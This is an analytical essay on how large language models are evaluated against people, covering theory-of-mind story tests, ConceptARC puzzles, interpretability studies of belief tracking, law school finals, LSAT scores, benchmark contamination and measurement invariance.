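The theory-of-mind dispute began with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, but she reads the label. A child answers correctly by saying that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, although the child knows it contains popcorn.

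Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of theory-of-mind tasks, about as many as children aged three and a half, and that a January 2022 version solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. An early draft put GPT-3.5 level with nine-year-olds.

Within weeks, Ullman changed the stories so that Sam no longer had any reason to expect chocolate. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability of completing the sentence about Sam's belief. When Sam could not read, it gave 98%. Even when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself, it gave 87%. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark himself thinks the cat is in the basket. A model that had learned how such stories usually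 end would be expected to make these errors.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Ullman altered only two of Kosinski's 40 tasks. Shapira and her colleagues ran a wider set of six tests in 2023 and reached a similar conclusion. The models showed some theory-of-mind ability, but failed often enough on deliberately tricky versions to suggest they were using shortcuts.

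Kosinski's published paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used much stricter scoring. Each task now included a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The GPT-3.5 model that Ullman had tested solved 20% of the tasks, which supported his doubts about it. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds. A model that always gave the usual ending would fail the true-belief stories, so GPT-4's score is a real improvement.

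In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that published Kosinski's paper, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) welcomed the control stories but asked for tests of other simple explanations, such as learned associations. Researchers already run such tests before crediting animals with a theory of mind.

### Comparing the models with people

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble people, but he did not test this. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested both people and models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. In their main experiment, both did almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT models again did badly on Ullman's changed versions, but the 757 people who tried those versions also failed on half of them.

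This weakens the case for calling the models brittle, but it does not show that people and models failed for the same reason. Strachan and colleagues suggested that both might stick to a familiar script or overlook a physical fact, such as what transparency means. Some evidence supports the second explanation for models. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out the physical implications of Ullman's changes corrected many of the errors. A model that needs this help lacks some common sense, but it may still be able to work out what Sam believes once it knows what she can see.

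Strachan and colleagues also found a case in which a low score hid an ability. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, and the question is whether she knew they were new. The right answer is no, but GPT-4 usually answered that it didn't have enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Llama 2, a model from Meta, had beaten people on the original question, but further tests suggested that its advantage was illusory, because it tended to answer that characters didn't know things regardless of the story.

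By 2025 the debate had partly moved on from whether models pass theory of mind tests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which Ullman wrote with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa, lists many tests on which GPT-4 matched people. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 reached adult level on questions about what one person thinks another person believes a third knows, and beat adults on chains of six such steps. GPT-4 was nearly three years old when that paper came out, so the result is weak evidence of how the models of 2026 would do on Ullman's stories.

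### Reasoning models on Mitchell's own test

Newer evidence comes from ConceptARC, the set of puzzles on which GPT-4 had done worse than people in 2023. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and their designers meant them to be easy for people.

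In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three reasoning models, LLMs that produce a long stretch of working before they answer. The researchers included Mitchell, the sceptic behind the test. With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 77% right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 60%. People got 73%, so on accuracy alone the best model had overtaken them in about two years.

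The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid because the colour numbers were arbitrary. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini also came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

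That comparison is limited because the researchers could not classify about 19% of people's rules for correct answers. People also saw pictures, while the models saw numbers, and people given numbers might have used some of the same shortcuts. Most of o3's correct answers still came with the intended rule, so shortcuts account for only part of its score.

When the models received the puzzles as images, o3's score fell to 6%, or 29% if it could run code. With code, it produced the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, more than it solved. Mitchell's earlier objection that the visual part was missing therefore still mattered in 2025, though the models often had more trouble drawing the right grid than finding the rule.

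*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether newer models could use a rule in several ways. The test drew on 400 public puzzles from ARC, Chollet's older set, on which ConceptARC is modelled. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of them in the normal way. The models then had to write a program for the rule, tell right examples from wrong ones, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result. Gemini did all five tasks for 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 for 47% and Claude for 38%.

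Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. But on 50 new puzzles, the five models in the study passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence of brittleness because the researchers didn't give people the same five tests. They checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the normal way. They also generally ran the models on settings that limited how much reasoning they did.

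Another team that included researchers from Mitchell's institute tested how reliably models apply a rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

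Mondorf and colleagues took this as a lack of robustness. But if the model's errors had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten grids for only about 1% of the puzzles. It seems to have inferred some rules reliably and others only in part. The eight reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. Contamination may explain some of that gap, because the originals had been public since 2023, but the new puzzles may also be harder.

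### Looking inside the models

A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Ullman and Webb took opposite sides of the argument, but both wanted researchers to look inside the models. Researchers can do this with open-weight models by tracing and altering their calculations.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which Webb co-authored, examines Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. It describes three steps carried out by attention heads, the parts of an LLM that pass information between words. Suppose the text reads "dog cat dog, red blue red, pen cup" and the model has to supply the next word. Heads in the early layers replace the words with abstract symbols, so that each group becomes A B A. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier groups to predict that A comes next.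 Heads in the later layers then look up which word A stands for in this group, and the model answers "pen".

This procedure would work with words that had never appeared together in training, so it does more than recall memorized answers. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) followed small networks as they learned a similar task. Networks trained on few words and few rules first solved it with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. A network can therefore get the right answers by a shortcut at first and by a general rule later, and a test score may not distinguish the two.

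*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which Shapira co-authored, applied the same approach to stories about belief, in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The researchers found that the model labels each character, object and state by its order in the story. When asked what a character believes, the model uses those labels to look back for the matching state. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further lookup adds what the observed character did.

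This is the kind of evidence Ullman asked for, and it counts against his suspicion that models only learn to cover the space of likely examples. The model tracks who knows what by a method that works for different names and objects. But the stories were short and stated explicitly who could see whom. In the transparent-bag story, a model has to infer that Sam can see the popcorn. If it doesn't, it will give the wrong answer even if it tracks beliefs well. Ullman could also accept the mechanism but deny that looking up labels amounts to a theory of mind. Neither study could examine GPT-4 or o3, because OpenAI has not published their weights.

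## Fresh exams and tests designed for AI, 2024 to 2026

One explanation Heaven considered for GPT-4's marks was that it had seen so many past papers that it could simply complete the answers. A fresh exam, which the model cannot have seen in training, is a good way to test this. By 2026 researchers had given several such exams to much stronger models, which scored higher than GPT-4.

### Law school finals

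Professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave their own final exams to OpenAI's models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. In an earlier round, GPT-4-turbo earned grades between B+ and D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and six colleagues tried the reasoning model o3 on eight finals. It got three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*.

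The B was in Administrative Law. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled Chevron, the case under which American courts had for forty years accepted federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, and o3's training data did not include the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2023 that a model might pass exams and then fail when a court had just changed the law. But a good student who had missed the news would have made the same mistake, so this is poor evidence of shallow reasoning. It is better evidence that o3 had not memorised the answers, because a model that had not seen a famous ruling from 2024 is unlikely to have seen finals from 2025, unless a professor had reused old questions.

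One of the B+ grades, in Secured Transactions, was also easy to explain, because the researchers had left out a key part of the exam instructions. The grading was not fully blind. For the next round, the researchers planned to have the registrar paste the model's answers into the usual exam software, and to tell the model to make occasional spelling mistakes, so that graders could not tell which answers were the model's.

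In spring 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 on its "xhigh" reasoning setting. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists the grades as two A+s, three As, two As and a B+. Because As appear twice in the list, the second pair are probably A-minuses with the minus signs missing.

The researchers thought that GPT-5.5 had arguably done worse than o3, but that depends on whether one counts o3's two explained low grades, in Administrative Law and Secured Transactions. If an A+ is 4.3, an A 4.0, an A-minus 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and a B 3.0, GPT-5.5 averaged 3.9 and o3 averaged 3.8, or 4.0 without those two exams. Differences this small mean little with eight exams, and the researchers acknowledged that the apparent plateau might be noise. The improvement on GPT-4-turbo is much harder to attribute to chance.

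### A perfect LSAT score

GPT-4 had scored 163 on the LSAT, where the top score is 180. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the 77-question exam from April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered every question correctly with a plain prompt. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with two other prompts. GPT-5 missed one question, which is still enough for a 180. The median score for students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

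The training cut-off dates that Ku lists for the models all fall before the exam, but a model may still have seen later text. GPT-4's training data included a little text from after its stated cut-off, and Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, months after the exam. Ku therefore also gave the models 1,037 questions from ten older tests that they could have seen in training. The five best models got 97% to 99% of these right, and 96% to 100% of the new ones. If they had been recalling answers, they should have done clearly better on the old questions.

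A perfect score also takes some luck. Kimi K2 Thinking got 97.2% of the older questions right, and a model with that accuracy would answer 77 in a row correctly about one time in nine. It missed one question with one of the other two prompts and three with the other. The difference between 76 and 77 therefore matters less than the fact that five models from five companies all scored close to the maximum.

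Ku also looked for the brittleness that Heaven had described. On the larger set, shuffling the answer choices changed the five best models' scores by at most 0.3 percentage points, and changing the prompt changed them by less than one point. By contrast, Martínez had found a gap of almost nine points between prompts when GPT-4 took the bar exam's multiple-choice section. On this kind of question, the strongest models' scores no longer depend much on presentation. However, Ku did not reword the questions themselves, which would have been closer to what Mitchell and Ullman had done.

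### Problems without known answers

Mathematics provides stronger evidence against memorisation, because AI has now solved previously unsolved problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they comprise 372 families of related results from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that most results took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

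The model learned a great deal of mathematics from other people's work, as every mathematician does, but it could not have copied these answers because they did not yet exist. The results rule out the general claim that LLMs can only repeat their training data. They do not show that a particular exam score is free of memorisation, because a model that can solve new problems may still have memorised the answers to old ones.

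There are signs that this still happens on popular public benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) finds that 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test on subjects from law to chemistry, are contaminated. Rewording the questions lowered the scores of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. Contamination may not explain the whole drop. Science and engineering questions were the most contaminated group overall, but scores fell most in law and ethics, where rewording can easily make a question harder or less clear.

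Memorisation is therefore a reason to distrust scores on old public tests. It cannot explain the results on the newest LSAT or in mathematics.

### Measurement invariance

A genuine score can still mislead if people read too much into it. Ku notes that among people, the LSAT is the strongest single predictor of first-year law school grades. Something similar may hold for models, since GPT-5 came close to a perfect LSAT and its successor GPT-5.5 got mostly As at Maryland, but this is still only one exam predicting another. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake, AI-generated cases. The bar exam supplies the documents for its practical tasks, so a high mark doesn't guarantee that a model will cite real cases when it has to find them itself.

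Before comparing people with models, Sühr and colleagues want evidence of measurement invariance, which means that equal ability gives both groups the same chances of each score. To test this, they use a simple model of a single question:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on the question and ξ is the ability. The intercept α is the expected score when ξ is zero, the loading λ is how much the score rises per point of ability, and ε is noise. Researchers estimate α and λ separately for people and models. If the estimates clearly differ, the same score means different things in the two groups.

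Suppose, for example, that examiners mark a legal essay out of 10 and ability also runs from 0 to 10. For people, the intercept α is 1 and the slope λ is 0.8. For models, α is 5 and λ is 0.4, perhaps because they write fluent, well-organised essays even when they know little law. A mark of 7 then indicates an ability of 7.5 in a person (1 + 0.8 × 7.5) but only 5 in a model (5 + 0.4 × 5). If only the intercepts differed, one extra mark would reflect the same gain in ability for both, but people's marks would not be directly comparable with models' marks.

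Models can answer personality questionnaires differently from people. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people who saw the same item twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time, while a model called Scout did so about 93% of the time. But Scout also agreed with both of two opposite statements, or disagreed with both, about 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people. Repeating an item is a reasonable check on whether a person is paying attention, but it would have wrongly suggested that Scout was a careful respondent.

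Not every difference in scores is a failure of invariance. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, includes questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance. People got 87.2% of the first kind right and 71.3% of the second, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% and 85.6%. GPT-6 Astra's drop is smaller in percentage points, but the odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of about 2.7 for both. The second kind of question may therefore be harder by the same amount for people and for GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra better at both kinds. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

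A proper test of invariance needs many test takers, and it is unclear what would count as a representative sample of LLMs. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals.

Comparisons between models have a related problem. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 in chemistry, so in a plain average, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry. A developer could raise a model's overall score by training it on law, but that wouldn't mean the model had become more intelligent in general.

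Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found another difficulty in identifying the abilities behind benchmark scores. Psychologists identify human abilities with factor analysis, which searches for a few hidden traits that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. When Kearns applied it to LLMs, the main factor seemed to reflect largely model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. It was better at predicting results on benchmarks it had not used. This is an early step towards the tests designed for AI that Sühr and colleagues want.

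### The case for keeping human tests

Sühr and colleagues concede that comparing models with people on human tests "can offer valuable insights into LLM capabilities". They also discuss the view that benchmarks drive progress even when nobody knows exactly what they measure. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition test sets with new pictures, accuracy changed but their ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. On this view, a benchmark can identify the better model even if the score means little.

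Sühr and colleagues reply that rankings are stable only when the models have learned from the same data. People and LLMs learn from different data, so a model that beats people on one exam may lose to them on a similar one. The reply is sound, but it weakens their concession that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, since companies train their LLMs on different data, much of it secret.

Human exams still have advantages that a test designed for AI would lack at first. Teachers and examiners have refined the questions over decades, and there are thousands of human results to compare with. At Maryland, the students' curve showed that o3's best answers were as good as those of the best students. We would lose this information about the answers if such tests stopped, and it is useful even if o3 produced them in a different way.

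### A review of 445 benchmarks

Heaven had reported calls for more rigorous testing, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how far researchers had got. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced LLM benchmarks, drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
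| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Reused earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Used human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues also describe the 38.2% as the share that reused data from "previous benchmarks or human exams". That cannot be right if 42.6% reused earlier benchmarks alone, so the narrower description in the table is safer. The review required some judgement, and two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately well, scoring 0.52 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also left out tests that companies publish outside conferences, so it misses many of the exam results that reach the press.

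Several of the recommendations apply directly to exams. Bean and colleagues prefer new questions to reused ones, and advise keeping some questions secret so that later models can be tested on questions they weren't trained on. They suggest asking the same question in several wordings, which human exams rarely do because people don't need it. They also suggest separately testing any other skill a question requires, such as following a strict answer format, so that a formatting mistake, for example, isn't counted as a lack of knowledge.

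Their best example of a human exam that misleads is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school pupils. Candidates may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. LLMs had more trouble with large numbers, so a high AIME score would not have predicted their performance on similar problems with less convenient numbers. Even if every question were new and every answer correct, the exam would not reveal this weakness, which matters in practice. A model that can run code can avoid the weakness by leaving the arithmetic to a program.

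### Methods from research on animals and infants

Lucy Cheke, one of two researchers in Heaven's article who made more specific proposals, recommended the kind of controlled experiments used on animals. When a rat finds its way through a maze, it may be following a smell, remembering a sequence of turns or using landmarks. Researchers can rule out these explanations one at a time by washing the maze, starting the rat from another point or moving the landmarks. Cheke thought the same approach would work for LLMs, with researchers changing the language instead of the maze. Some of the theory-of-mind retests came close to this, including Kosinski's, which used matched control stories.

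*TuringSpace* (2026) looks for causes in a different way. It tests models on interactive visual puzzles and sorts all 380 failures of three leading models by whether the first decisive error was in reading the picture, drawing a conclusion from a correct reading, or carrying out the moves. In 152 cases (40%), the model had misjudged depth. One model, asked to order glasses by how much water they held, put the nearest glass first because it looked largest. Only 12 failures came from poor planning. A score alone would not have shown this, and people might have blamed the models' reasoning. But sorting failures afterwards is weaker than Cheke's method, which here would mean changing the depth cues and checking whether the errors changed with them.

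Laura Weidinger proposed replacing one overall test of an LLM with a battery of smaller ones, an idea that came from research on infants who cannot yet speak. Psychologists studying whether an infant understands helping may also test whether it understands hindering. An infant could pass one test for an unrelated reason, such as liking a particular toy, but is less likely to pass a whole set of related tests that way. Weidinger later co-wrote a 2025 paper calling for a science of AI evaluation, with measures that reflect real-world performance and that researchers keep refining.

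*HumanSightBench* (2026) takes the battery approach, whether or not its designers borrowed it from psychology. It divides visual perception into 21 abilities and scores each one separately. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them. The separate scores also show a weakness in counting that the overall scores hide. Overall accuracy rose from model to model, but accuracy on counting stayed between 4.6% and 27.5%, and all the models failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions.

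Both methods are slow. Cheke told Heaven that a team might study rat behaviour for years, and Ullman complained that by the time researchers had tested one model, a new one had replaced it. Researchers can at least reuse a battery of questions on each new model, but they often have to design a controlled experiment around the particular way a model fails.

### Reliability on easy questions

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google returned to the puzzle behind Heaven's remark about a machine that passes the bar exam but flunks preschool. Their paper, *Humanity's First Exam*, tests how often a model fails at easy problems, whereas most benchmarks look for the hardest problems it can solve. In one question, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of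 each word in a neon sign.

The test has 544 questions in groups of four. Each group has an original question and close variants of it, so the test checks for brittleness as well as for errors on a single question. Kelly and colleagues measured how often 18 models got a question right on one try, and how often they did so consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to be consistent, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several chances, all five solved every group at least once, so they had the necessary abilities but did not use them reliably. Among the weaker models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently reached 80 percentage points.

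Some of the fall is simple arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still more useful to a company that wants to automate a task, because the company may have to run the task thousands of times without anyone checking the result.

The questions are also not a fair sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if people would find the failure absurd. The best models would presumably do better on easy questions not selected this way. The test can show that surprising failures still happen and where they are concentrated, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

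Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text, probably because a model that misreads a picture bases its later reasoning on the mistake. This fits o3's poor results on Mitchell's puzzles when they were presented as images. The bar exam and the LSAT don't test this weakness because they consist entirely of text.
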